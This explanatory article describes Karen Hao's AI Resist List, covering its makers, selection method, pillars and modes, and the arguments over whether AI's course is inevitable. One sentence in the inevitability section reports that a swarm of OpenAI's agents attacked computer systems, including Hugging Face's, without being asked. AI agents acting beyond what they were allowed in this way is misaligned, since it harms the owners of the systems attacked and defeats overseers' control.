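# The AI Resist List: Karen Hao's Record of Resistance to the AI Industry

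## The launch of the AI Resist List and the book behind it

The AI Resist List is a website about people who oppose the large artificial intelligence companies or are trying to build alternatives to them. The journalist Karen Hao launched it on 20 May 2026 with a group of other journalists, scholars and AI researchers. It opened with about thirty examples of resistance from around the world, including a lawsuit over a data center in New Mexico and a Japanese union's dispute with IBM over the company's use of AI in setting wages. Eight more entries, called "Possible Futures," cover projects that the list's creators present as alternatives to Silicon Valley's way of developing AI. In her announcement, which spitevillage (2026) reposted in *Karen Hao's AI Resist List*, Hao linked the launch date to the first anniversary of her book *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI, the company that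 makes ChatGPT.

The AI Resist List launched on 20 May 2026, though some aggregator sites wrongly give 23 May. In *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (2026), an article published on 21 May, Petra Molnar wrote that the list had "launched yesterday." The date also matches the first anniversary of the book, which came out on 20 May 2025, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's short profile *Karen Hao*.

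Three organizations supported the project. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after her ouster from Google, where she had co-led the Ethical AI team. She wanted a place for AI research outside the industry's influence, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations were among its first funders, according to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021). We and AI is a London nonprofit that volunteers have run since 2020. It teaches critical thinking about AI and aims to give the public more say in whether and how people use it, according to *We and AI* in the British research directory Mapping the Arts and Humanities. The Refugee Law Lab at York University in Toronto does research and advocacy on AI and border-control technology that affect refugees and other non-citizens. Molnar is on its team,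 according to the lab's *About Us*.

None of these groups is a neutral observer, and the people who made the list do not claim to be. Sarah Ruth and Marion Meyers (2026), who worked on the list as copywriter and project manager respectively, describe it in *Tech Futures* as a "curated journalistic resource." They also write that they hope it will counter "technofascism" and encourage people who feel they have no say over technology. The list is therefore advocacy, made by people with journalistic and scholarly habits. Its makers also say they picked a sample and did not try to be comprehensive, so the number of entries is not a measure of how much resistance there is.

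### The technology in dispute

The opening statement of the AI Resist List compares the word "AI" to "transportation," which covers both bicycles and rockets. The list's makers object specifically to generative AI, meaning systems that companies train on very large bodies of data to produce text, images, code or sound on request. The statement mentions ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until its output fits the patterns in the data. Training a bigger model on more data takes more of this arithmetic, which has to run on physical computers.

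Data centers are buildings full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, and many operators use water to remove it. "Hyperscale" is the industry's term for the largest data centers and for the few companies that run them, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The term has no single agreed threshold, but after a fight over a Meta project in the town of Zeewolde, the Netherlands confined hyperscale facilities of more than 70 megawatts to two designated sites, according to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). Developers now give the power demand of their biggest projects in gigawatts (1 gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts).

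Most people who use a chatbot never see the infrastructure behind it. But a data center needs land, a grid connection and usually somebody's permission, so opponents have a specific project to challenge.

### Hao and *Empire of AI*

Before becoming a journalist, Hao earned a mechanical engineering degree at MIT and worked at a startup that had spun out of Google's experimental division, according to her website. Wikipedia's *Karen Hao* lists her as writing for Quartz from 2017, MIT Technology Review from 2018, The Wall Street Journal from 2022 and The Atlantic from 2023.

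Hao's profile of OpenAI, the first by any journalist, set her course. In 2019 the company was still a nonprofit with a public commitment to openness, and it let her in for three days. She later said she got the assignment because OpenAI was not yet important enough for the magazine's senior AI reporter. One of her first questions was why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this problem rather than another. Greg Brockman, then the chief technology officer, paused for about twelve seconds. Hao told this story in a public conversation that Carole Cadwalladr (2026) published in *It's not progress, and we can stop it*. She came away from the visit convinced that the company's public account of itself had little to do with what it was doing. After the profile ran, OpenAI stopped giving her interviews.

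Hao had the idea of empire before she planned a book about OpenAI. While reporting from 2019 on, she kept coming across firms from rich countries that went to poorer ones for cheap labor or loosely protected data. Facial recognition companies, for example, were collecting images of Black faces in South Africa while critics attacked their products for failing on dark skin. She gathered such cases in a 2021 series, *AI Colonialism*, as she told Justin Hendrix (2025) in *Decolonizing the Future*. The book draws on some 300 interviews with about 260 people, around 90 of them from OpenAI. The company declined to cooperate, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly criticized the book. It won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction. Hao had to correct the book's figures on water, acknowledging the error in November 2025 after Andy Masley and others checked its facts, as Wikipedia's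 *Empire of AI* records.

In the prologue, reprinted as *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, Hao explains the term "empire" by comparing AI companies to colonial powers. Colonial powers seized resources that were not theirs, and AI companies take the work of artists and writers, people's posts, and land, energy and water. Empires also exploited the labor of the people they ruled, and the companies, she writes, pay workers in countries such as Kenya very little to sort and clean data. One of those she met, Mophat Okinyi, worked for a contractor with a quota of 15,000 pieces of sexual content a month, so that OpenAI could build a filter. Empires claimed a civilizing mission, much as the companies promise to benefit all of humanity, and each empire justified itself by pointing to its rivals. In Masters of Scale's *How today's AI giants mirror global empires of the past*, she also argued that empires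 monopolize the production of knowledge, a trait that matters a good deal to the researchers among the list's makers. In her account, most AI researchers now depend on the industry for their pay or funding.

Hao acknowledges that AI companies do not engage in the overt violence of colonial rule, which is a major limit to her comparison of them with empires. Force made colonial empires hard to leave, whereas a customer who dislikes a chatbot can close the account. The comparison works better for people who never signed up and so cannot leave this way, such as a household that shares a river basin with a data center or a writer whose books have already gone into the training data.

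Hao attributes the industry's present size mainly to rivalry. In her account, OpenAI presented itself as the good laboratory that had to reach artificial general intelligence (a loosely defined point at which machines match human intelligence) before less scrupulous ones did. To stay ahead, it rapidly increased the size of its models, data and computers, and Google, Meta and newer firms such as Anthropic then had to do the same or drop out. Hao and her colleagues call this "scale at all costs." In the prologue, she cites an estimate that GPT-4 was more than fifteen thousand times larger than GPT-1, released five years earlier. She also writes that employees at the Chinese company Baidu who were using AI to look for new drugs had to suspend their work and hand over their chips for a chatbot. Meyers, the list's project manager, gave her own definition to the Indian science magazine Shaastra: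 "scale-at-all-costs machine learning built on massive data extraction."

Hao objects to how companies build AI, not to AI itself. *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?*, a review of the book in Science News, interprets her argument the same way. Hao prefers small systems that engineers train on carefully chosen data for one task, such as forecasting the weather or fitting more renewable power into a grid. She told the climate news outlet Drilled that the companies had no scientific justification for choosing scale instead.

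That goes too far. Models became much more capable as companies enlarged them, which is a technical reason to continue, whatever one thinks of the downsides. A weather model also can't write software or draft a letter, so her alternative is partly a different product rather than a cheaper version of the same one. Her argument is stronger when she asks who made the choice. A few executives chose a method that burdens a great many people, almost none of whom had a say in the decision.

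The prologue ends with advice to policymakers, human rights organizations and research funders. By the week of publication, Hao had given up on at least part of it. She told Hendrix that when people asked what to do, she used to say "regulation at the federal level," but events in Washington had persuaded her that no help would come from the top. She had started instead to think about what goes into an AI system (data, computing power, labor) and to call each ingredient a site of "democratic contestation," where the people who supply it could refuse. The AI Resist List recognizably presents the same idea a year later, with examples. Its makers sorted the entries under nine "pillars" that support the industry, including data and labor.

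### The interview of 22 May

Two days after the launch, Hao appeared by video link from London on Democracy Now!, an American news program with a left-wing audience, for a short interview with Amy Goodman and Juan González. The transcript, *AI Resist List*, is the source of the project's most widely repeated claim. Hao said that in 2025 "these data center protests successfully stalled over $100 billion worth of these ..." She repeated the figure the same day in her conversation with Cadwalladr before an audience at Conway Hall in London. She named no source either time, and other totals for the year are higher. The New Republic's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Are on the Same Side*, published the same week, reports at least $156 billion in projects blocked or stalled.

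She attributed the protests mainly to inequality. Americans are angry, she said, at a "huge chasm" between a country that is about to produce its first trillionaire and the many people who struggle to feed their children. A data center makes the chasm visible because it uses a lot of energy and fresh water and raises the neighbors' utility bills for a technology that makes the same billionaires richer. She thinks this is why the opposition "really does cut across political lines." Polling fits the last point reasonably well. The New Republic cites a Gallup survey in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, and an Economist/YouGov survey in which 70 percent, including 68 percent of Republicans, thought AI was advancing too quickly. Neither result shows that inequality is the reason, and people who attend a county meeting about noise or a water main may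 have other concerns.

The hosts also asked Hao about the news that President Trump had called off a ceremony the day before, where he was expected to sign an executive order on AI. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor David Sacks had reportedly warned him about the new rules. Hao took this as a perfect illustration of her thesis that tech billionaires had "fused with the state" and were overriding a public that wants regulation. She was more certain of the cause than Goodman, who had said only that the warnings were reported.

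The next topic was jobs. Meta had sent layoff notices to about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, while turning the company toward AI. Hao warned against reading such cuts as proof that AI had already replaced the workers. She said companies were saving money because AI costs them so much, and betting that they could automate the jobs later. She gave no figures for this. Both explanations can also be true, because a firm may cut staff to pay for chips and find that the remaining staff get more work done with AI than before.

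That same week, on Monday 18 May, a federal jury in California rejected Musk's suit against OpenAI and Altman because he had waited too long to bring it. Musk had wanted more than $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal from the board and a return to nonprofit status. Goodman mentioned the case only in her introduction, but Hao had already written about it in the Guardian before the trial ended. In a passage that The New Republic quotes, she wrote that "nothing about this trial or OpenAI's financial structure" would change the companies' "imperial drive." The magazine also reports her view that quarrels among tech leaders distract from the local fights that actually slow them down. Hao doubts that the public gains much when one billionaire sues another, but she does not dismiss lawsuits in general. The list includes some, such as the New Mexico case in which community members are challenging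 their county's approval of a data center.

### Reception

The list got a warm welcome from a fairly small circle. Several of the longer notices, including Molnar's article and Ruth and Meyers's, came from people who had contributed to it. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), where Molnar is a faculty associate, pointed its readers to her article under the same title, *The World Is Already Resisting AI*. Among people with no evident tie to the project, the blogger at spitevillage was "extremely excited" and liked the illustrations. beSpacific's *The AI Resist List* passed on the opening statement without much comment, and Wolfgang Hauptfleisch largely summed up his verdict in his title, *Resistance Against AI Is Not Futile. A List Is A Good Start*. Hao's interviews almost certainly reached more people than any of these.

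Published criticism of the list itself is hard to find. The closest is a general argument about anti-AI protest by Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix (2026), two scholars who are also critical of corporate hype. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, they argue that "AI" has no coherent referent, and that people who protest against it as though it were a single agent reinforce the hype and power of the companies they oppose. This criticism only partly applies to the list. The makers' statement begins with the bicycles and the rockets, then specifies which systems and companies they mean. But a few paragraphs later, the heading that invites visitors to act, "What can I do to resist AI?", refers to AI as a single thing.

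## How the entries were chosen and sorted

Hao's team chose their sample in a way that limits what anyone can learn from it. Molnar, of the Refugee Law Lab, gives the fullest account of the method, and nobody outside the project seems to have checked it.

### From the first search to publication

Two journalists did the first search for candidates. Wael Qarssifi, who is from Syria, has reported on surveillance there, in Malaysia and in the European Union. Verónica Martínez is a reporter and photojournalist in the neighboring border cities of Ciudad Juárez and El Paso. Both were fellows of the Migration and Technology Monitor, which follows the technology that governments use on people who cross borders. Molnar writes that the team chose them deliberately. Researchers who document harm from technology often take knowledge out of a community, process it elsewhere and return something the community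 neither recognizes nor controls. Qarssifi and Martínez had first-hand knowledge of surveillance and borders. Between them they spoke Arabic and Spanish, and they had contacts in their regions.

The drawback is that scouts' languages and contacts shape which cases they find. Doña Ana County, where residents are suing over a data center, borders El Paso, and the case may well have reached the list that way. Two scouts who spoke Hindi and Indonesian would probably have found different cases. The rest of the team, spread over seven time zones, may have partly corrected for this.

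The makers also knew some of their examples already. Permacomputing, a movement for less wasteful and less extractive computing, is one of the "Possible Futures." Volunteers from We and AI, one of the three supporting organizations, had cited the movement's wiki in a paper seven months before the launch. We and AI also coordinates Better Images of AI, a free library of more accurate pictures of the technology, which is on the main list.

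Before publication, the team contacted every initiative it planned to name and listed only those that agreed. According to Molnar, the one exception was an individual whom the team could not reach but whose details a lawsuit had already documented extensively. The team also checked the descriptions several times for accuracy and safety, since a careless detail can expose a worker to an employer or an activist to the police.

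The consent rule is closer to the ethics of research on human subjects than to ordinary news reporting, where a reporter who covers a strike doesn't ask the union's permission to mention it. The rule makes sense for people such as content moderators in Kenya, who may have a lot to lose from publicity. It also keeps off the list groups that are too frightened to appear, groups that have dissolved and can't answer an email, and perhaps groups that lost badly and would rather not appear. Molnar doesn't say how many groups declined or never replied, which would help a good deal in judging the effect.

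It is hard to see how the rule applied to the entry "Microslop," an insult for the output of Microsoft's AI features. The many people who use the term online never formed a group. Perhaps the team asked whoever runs the website of that name.

In *Introducing the Resist List*, Ruth and Meyers (2026) invite readers to contribute to the "growing repository" and mention a contact form. They want initiatives that argue for a collectively decided future, "against inevitability or technofascism." They don't explain who reads the proposals or whether new entries go through the same checks as the old ones.

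For the version that launched, a team searched for entries, chose them, asked permission and wrote the descriptions. Some coverage has called the list crowdsourced, which is wrong, at least for that version. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) calls it a "global database," which is fair enough, since the site has a "View as database" option.

### What the list contained

In her launch announcement, reposted by spitevillage, Hao lists "roughly 30 examples" of resistance "thus far," plus the eight "Possible Futures." Molnar mentions cases from nine countries: the United States, Britain, Germany, Chile, Uruguay, Kenya, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Japan and the Philippines. Ruth and Meyers add a school in Hong Kong and a Brazilian project that monitors police use of facial recognition. Among the "Possible Futures," they single out Te Hiku Media's speech-recognition tool for te reo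 Māori, the Māori language, which its developers based on the community's consent.

It is unclear how much the list has grown since. Hao's "thus far" suggested that more entries would follow, but neither she nor her colleagues appear to have published a later count. When Meyers spoke to Shaastra for its August 2026 issue, she described the breadth of the resistance but gave no number. The University of Michigan's *Against Surveillance and Spectacle* (2026) mentions two entries that the launch articles left out. They are Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures so that AI models trained on them without permission learn the wrong things, and No Palantir in the NHS, a campaign to remove an American data company from Britain's health service. Both may have been on the list from the start, because none of the launch articles covered all thirty entries.

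Nearly six in ten of the entries tagged with a specific region come from the Global Majority, the makers' term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. The figure excludes entries tagged "Global," such as Microslop and Better Images of AI. Taken literally, "Global Majority" also covers Japan and Hong Kong, which are rich, and Molnar doesn't explain how the team counted them.

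The percentage depends on where the team looked. Molnar writes that they deliberately focused on these regions because AI systems often arrive there with fewer legal safeguards and more potential for harm. In her view, a map drawn mainly from Silicon Valley or Brussels "would be a map of the wrong thing." That is a good reason for the choice, but it means the percentage isn't evidence that resistance is more common in those regions. More than four in five people live there, so the list still underrepresents them relative to their population.

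### The nine pillars

The site groups its entries by which of the industry's nine pillars they put pressure on: narrative, funding, data, data centers, resource extraction, labor, adoption, surveillance and policy. The makers borrowed the idea from Choose Democracy, an American group with a similar list against authoritarianism.

The list's own site gives instructions under the pillars, with the entries as examples. The narrative pillar opens with "Call out the Hype." Narrower suggestions follow, such as "Change the language," which leads to Microslop, and "Document when AI fails," which leads to a service where the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch collects reports of unjust treatment by algorithms. The makers also tagged the entries by region and type of action. Hauptfleisch describes the site as both a set of action points and a map of resources. He found nothing new in the action points but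 was glad to see them in one place.

The pillars differ in kind. Companies need money, data, minerals, labor and data centers to train a large model, and afterward they need people to adopt it. Narrative and policy are more like the conditions under which companies do this. Surveillance fits least well because it is mostly something companies sell, although the contracts bring in money and political allies.

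Many entries could go under several pillars. For example, in 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter with three demands: no AI that runs on dirty energy, no AI without a say for employees, and no AI for violence, surveillance or deportation. The letter could reasonably go under data centers, labor or surveillance. A count of entries per pillar would therefore mostly reflect how the editors chose to sort them.

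### The four modes

We and AI's scheme groups actions by what people are doing. Duarte, Kherroubi Garcia, Anshur and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* as a taxonomy of efforts to defy the claim that AI will develop along its present course whatever the public does. They also meant it as a "call to unity" for people who challenge the power behind the technology. We and AI says the response to the paper was "immediate and overwhelming," and that even corporate channels praised it.

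Kherroubi Garcia (2026), who co-wrote the paper, roughly defines the four modes in *Crafting Participatory Tech Futures*. Resisting means organized opposition to many kinds of AI technology and practice, by people who understand in depth how these perpetuate socioeconomic injustice. Refusing can rest on the same understanding but is more individual, local or targeted, as when a teacher won't use large language models in class. Reclaiming means building AI technologies, or promoting ways of using AI, around the needs of a grassroots or minority community. Reimagining draws on historical and marginalized forms of knowledge to design technologies that respect different societies and environments. He calls it perhaps the most abstract of the four and also the most visionary, because it starts from the future people want rather than the AI they already have.

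Molnar writes that the makers organized the list around these four overlapping modes, but the headings a visitor sees are the pillars. The modes matter more to how the site is divided into two parts. Ruth and Meyers describe the section on alternatives as the place for people who are already "reimagining and reclaiming AI," so the main list roughly covers resisting and refusing.

Microslop and Better Images of AI show how the two schemes differ. The makers filed both under the narrative pillar because both try to change how people talk about AI or picture it. That pillar reflects their common target, the hype that helps companies attract money and customers. Their modes differ, however. Better Images of AI comes closest to reclaiming because its volunteers make something for other people to use, though it is a picture library, not an AI system.

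Microslop is harder to place. It is certainly opposition, but Kherroubi Garcia defines resisting as requiring a deep understanding of injustice, and many people who used the word "Microslop" were probably just fed up with bad output. Refusing may fit better, since they were targeting one company's products. The site's makers use plainer action tags, which put Microslop with protests and campaigns and Better Images of AI with alternatives to Big Tech tools.

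Entries that share a mode can also have different aims. The New Mexico residents' lawsuit and the Japanese union's petition against IBM are both clear cases of resisting, but the residents are trying to stop a building, while the union wanted to know how an AI system helped set its members' pay.

Helena Prins, who advises on college teaching at BCcampus in British Columbia, also understands the modes differently. In *Against Inevitability*, she applies them to teaching, and reclaiming means turning away from the tools and back to what matters in education, such as relationships and human expertise. Te Hiku Media's speech tool is a model case of reclaiming in Kherroubi Garcia's sense but has little to do with Prins's. The four words work well for starting a discussion, but two researchers who used them to classify the same hundred campaigns would probably disagree about many of the campaigns.

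### What a sample of thirty can show

The title of Molnar's article says that the world is already resisting AI and that there is "a list to prove it." A list is enough to show that resistance exists, because one well-documented counterexample disproves the view that nobody objects to these companies, or that only Americans and Europeans do. The team contacted the people behind its cases. The sample is also varied. It includes an artist who made a browser plugin that makes chatbots run very slowly, and the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, which has nearly 900 members.

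Meyers told Shaastra that the makers wanted to "show how wide the resistance already is." The list does show a wide range of places and methods, but it doesn't measure the size of the resistance. The main list has only about thirty entries for every kind of action worldwide, while Juan González, interviewing Hao on Democracy Now!, described Americans turning out "by the hundreds and thousands" at local meetings to oppose data centers. Counting entries would badly underestimate the American opposition and wouldn't show whether Chile has more opposition than Uruguay. Hauptfleisch, who welcomed the project, thinks that a real movement doesn't exist yet, and thirty examples can't settle whether one does.

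It is not always obvious what should count as resistance to AI. Mental health workers at Kaiser Permanente in California held a five-day hunger strike and devoted 24 hours of it to the future role of AI in their field. The hunger strike was part of a six-and-a-half-month work stoppage over a new contract. Friends of the Congo has organized its annual Congo Week since 2008, long before ChatGPT. Both belong in a collection about people the industry affects, but it would be misleading to count either as a campaign that began because of AI.

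The list is an even worse guide to how often resistance works. Suppose activists run 1,000 campaigns and win 50, a success rate of 5 percent. If an editor who wants to encourage readers lists 20 of the winners and ten of the others, two thirds of the listed campaigns will be successes. There is no sign that Hao's team chose cases this crudely, and some of their cases were still undecided at the launch. But Hao told Democracy Now! that the project is "meant to center hope," which is a reason to favor encouraging cases.

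Molnar writes that the list "does not argue that resistance always succeeds," or that resistance will be enough to correct the imbalance of power. The clearest win she describes is the Japanese union's case against IBM, which ended in a settlement with agreements in the union's favor. To estimate how often opponents win, a researcher would have to start with a complete set of attempts, such as every data center proposal that met opposition in one state in one year, and follow each to the end.

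## Is the course of AI development inevitable?

According to Molnar, the core claim of the AI Resist List is that the companies' "scale at all costs" approach is not inevitable. The list doesn't claim that anyone can uninvent AI. Its opening statement gives two reasons why the approach could change: a "tiny elite" set the present course through thousands of subjective decisions, and that course continues because people everywhere take part in it or at least put up with it. If that is right, the elite could have decided otherwise, and the people who now cooperate could stop.

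This is a claim about what is possible, without any estimate of likelihood. An avoidable outcome can still be very likely, so a reader could fully accept the statement and still reasonably expect the same companies to be bigger in five years.

### What people mean by "inevitable"

*Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, the paper behind the list's four modes, describes how people commonly call AI inevitable either to persuade others to adopt it now or to make them prepare for developments that are still speculative. Ruth and Meyers add that governments also treat AI as inevitable when they ask for plans to deal with artificial general intelligence and treat AI skills as essential to future work, without first asking whether the industry is going in a good direction.

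People who call AI inevitable may mean that the systems will become more capable, that today's leading companies will build the best ones, or that everyone else must adopt the products on those companies' terms. Each claim needs its own evidence. Models could keep improving even if a court broke up the companies that make them, and those companies could keep building the best models while half the world's schools refused to use their chatbots.

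The list mainly disputes the claims about leadership and adoption. Its makers say much less about capability. Read literally, their sentence "Nothing about the current trajectory of AI development is inevitable" does cover capability, but then it is too strong. So many companies, universities and governments are working on better AI that further progress is about as safe a forecast as anyone can make about a technology. But the makers' case doesn't depend on that literal reading. Residents can challenge a data center's water permit however capable its models are. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly separates the two questions. It warns that accepting the industry's course as inevitable will deprive large parts of the public of their say, "whether or not the technology even works well."

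The claim that these companies will lead has considerable support. Training the largest models takes money and computers that few organizations have. Luccioni and LaCroix cite industry estimates that hyperscale operators and specialized AI clusters held around 22 percent of the world's data center capacity in 2018 and 48 percent in 2025, and will hold more than two thirds by 2031. The order among the leaders is less stable. By September 2026, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic, which makes Claude, was beating OpenAI "at its own game." This is unlikely to reassure Hao, because Anthropic develops AI by the same method.

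The terms of adoption are the easiest of these to change because legislators already change them. Since August 2026, the European Union has required companies that serve its citizens to mark AI-generated content. Luccioni and LaCroix report that Google had watermarked text in its Gemini app since 2024, and that OpenAI and Anthropic followed after the rule. The result is modest because OpenAI and Anthropic let only approved researchers and organizations use their detection tools, so a teacher can't yet use them to check a suspicious essay.

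### The case that nobody can stop it

The boldest argument for inevitability comes from the founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies humanity develops. They say somebody will build AI agents that do entire jobs, because such agents are worth far more to employers than tools that help workers do those jobs. The only real choice, they write, is whether to hasten this automation or wait for others to do it.

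Mechanize has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about incentives is serious. Still, the point supports a weaker claim than the one in the title. If people can hasten automation, then its timing is open, and timing matters a great deal. A vaccine is much more useful the year before an epidemic than the year after. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, answers that people can also choose the direction, by developing some technologies before others. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues describe one such direction, AI that adds to human creativity and cooperation instead of replacing people, and point out that the idea has a long history.

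Competition is the harder obstacle. If a leading laboratory stopped training new models for a year, its customers would move to a rival, some of its researchers would follow, and the next generation of models would arrive a little later from a company that cares less about the risks. The same reasoning applies to countries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this argument for years, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he repeats that not building AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers." In January 2026 he estimated that China was several years behind the United States in producing the most advanced chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He used that estimate to argue against helping China's AI industry. It also suggests that a short slowdown would harm America less than people fear, since a country several years ahead could lose part of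 its lead and still be ahead.

The argument from competition shows that restraint by one party achieves little, but it leaves open whether rivals can restrain themselves together. Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested this. Amodei's September essay called for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models by placing outside evaluators in each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably, as Karpf notes. On 29 September six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The United States and China also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

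So competitors can agree on something, but they have not agreed to go slower. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms of the White House meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Karpf doubts that the policing will work. He argues that bank supervisors have power because the government puts them there, whereas evaluators invited by a company, who earn a fifth of what its staff earn, will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He wants regulators to set the terms. He also agrees with the list's makers that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because rules change what is profitable.

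The pace of progress makes this more urgent. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. In September he reported that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement).

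Critics of the industry who expect the technology to disappoint therefore have a weak case. Luccioni and LaCroix, for example, cite a study in which software developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI tools, but the tools dated from early 2025. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) recommend a passage from Bender and Hanna's own book that calls the evidence for AI catastrophe thin or even nonexistent. That claim was easier to make before July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. The book also describes AI's enthusiasts and the people who predict catastrophe as two sides of one coin, because both believe that AI's development is inevitable. That is true of some of them, but people who campaign for a pause must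 believe that development can be stopped.

Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, seems to believe that powerful AI is coming but that people can still influence its speed and safeguards. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable." By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable."

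### Andreessen's argument about lives

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who co-founded Netscape, makes a moral argument against slowing AI. He writes that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He concludes that any slowing of AI will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder."

The rhetoric contains a sound point, which is that delay has victims, and they are hard to see because nobody can name them. If a diagnostic system would save 10,000 people a year, delaying it by two years would mean 20,000 more deaths. Public resistance sometimes has this effect. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of opposition to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

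Andreessen's claim is too broad because it covers "any" slowdown. A columnist at Fortune (2023) asked who was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end. Amodei also hopes AI will save lives. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still wants to slow down because he believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Whether he is right depends on how many people the delay would harm and how much risk it would remove, but Andreessen considers only the harm.

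Molnar quotes the manifesto as an example of industry talk that AI cannot be stopped, and says that it frames resistance both as futile and as murder. Andreessen's argument that slowing AI would kill people contradicts the claim that AI is inevitable, because slowing AI can only kill people if it is possible to slow AI. He also cites a precedent for stopping a technology when he warns that the "same bad ideas that effectively outlawed fission" will now threaten nuclear fusion.

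### Technologies that changed course

Nuclear power is a good test of the idea that a useful technology will spread whatever the public thinks. Andreessen recalls that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 American nuclear plants by the year 2000. The country has fewer than a hundred reactors today. Opposition was only part of the reason, since building costs also rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected. Germany and France give a cleaner comparison because they had the same scientific knowledge and traded in the same market. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023 after decades of protest, while France gets roughly two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

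The German case also supports Andreessen's complaint, because it shows that the public can change the course of a technology for the worse. Germany kept burning coal while it closed its reactors, and coal smoke kills people.

Europeans changed the terms on which genetically modified crops were adopted without stopping the technology. American farmers grow modified varieties on more than 90 percent of their maize and soy fields. In the European Union, a 2015 law lets member states ban the cultivation of such crops even when EU regulators have found them safe, and more than half of the states have used it. The research continued elsewhere, and European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported modified soy. These facts support the worry that restraint only moves the work abroad. Still, German and Iowan farmers work under very different rules, which is roughly the kind of result that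 many of the efforts on the list aim for.

Luccioni and LaCroix prefer the example of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to stop the destruction of the ozone layer. Governments signed it while the science was still developing, then had expert panels review progress and propose amendments well into the 2010s. The treaty directly counters the argument from competition, because countries bound their industries jointly. But it was an easier case than AI, because manufacturers could find substitutes for the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans, and governments did not see these products as a source of military advantage.

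AI is easier to move across borders than any of the three, since anyone with a copy of a model can send it abroad in minutes. The data centers and chips behind the largest models are much more like nuclear reactors, because they are expensive, visible and dependent on permits. The public therefore has more control over where and how fast companies build than over what people do with software that already exists. Several governments have tried to use that control. Luccioni and LaCroix list temporary halts to data center construction in San Francisco, New York State and Thailand.

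### The trouble with the word "AI"

Luccioni and LaCroix object to protests against "AI" because people use the word so loosely. It can mean a method, a model, an app, a research program or a machine that nobody has built, and experts have no agreed test for what counts as AI. Yet the word also suggests intelligence and independence, which makes it easy to overlook the humans responsible, as when "AI will take your job" leaves out the employer.

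Companies can profit from warnings that their products might end civilization, because an executive who gives such a warning also implies that the product is powerful. Protesters who repeat the warning help advertise it. Luccioni and LaCroix call this an inverted moral panic. In the moral panics that the sociologist Stanley Cohen described in 1972, authorities turn the public against a marginal group, whereas here companies spread alarm about their own product while asking for money to build more. They also object to talk of "rogue" agents after the Hugging Face attack, because it makes a security failure at OpenAI sound like a quirk of the technology.

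Luccioni and LaCroix give a good example of what vague language can excuse. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that the world would use a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years, but that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI." Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful to climate research are mostly small predictive ones, whereas the large language models behind the construction boom have shown little use there.

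The list's comparison of AI with transportation is useful because the benefits of bicycles don't justify a new motorway. But bicycles and rockets are separate machines, while one large model may write a student's essay, repair a hospital's software and help a chemist plan an experiment. A country that wanted only the last two would have to regulate how the model is used, because it couldn't choose a different machine for each task.

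It is less clear how far the criticism applies to real protests. Luccioni and LaCroix make a theoretical argument and don't measure whether protests have raised any company's value or influence. They give examples of confused protest, such as the vandals who wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute in Montreal. But they also describe data center moratoria, strikes and copyright lawsuits as direct reactions to material problems. The AI Resist List consists largely of actions like these, and some of them, such as a county's refusal of a building permit, don't depend on a definition of intelligence.

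They go too far when they conclude that policy meant to govern "AI" will necessarily fail. The European marking rule, which they credit with changing what OpenAI and Anthropic do, is part of a law called the AI Act.

### Institutions and the speed of change

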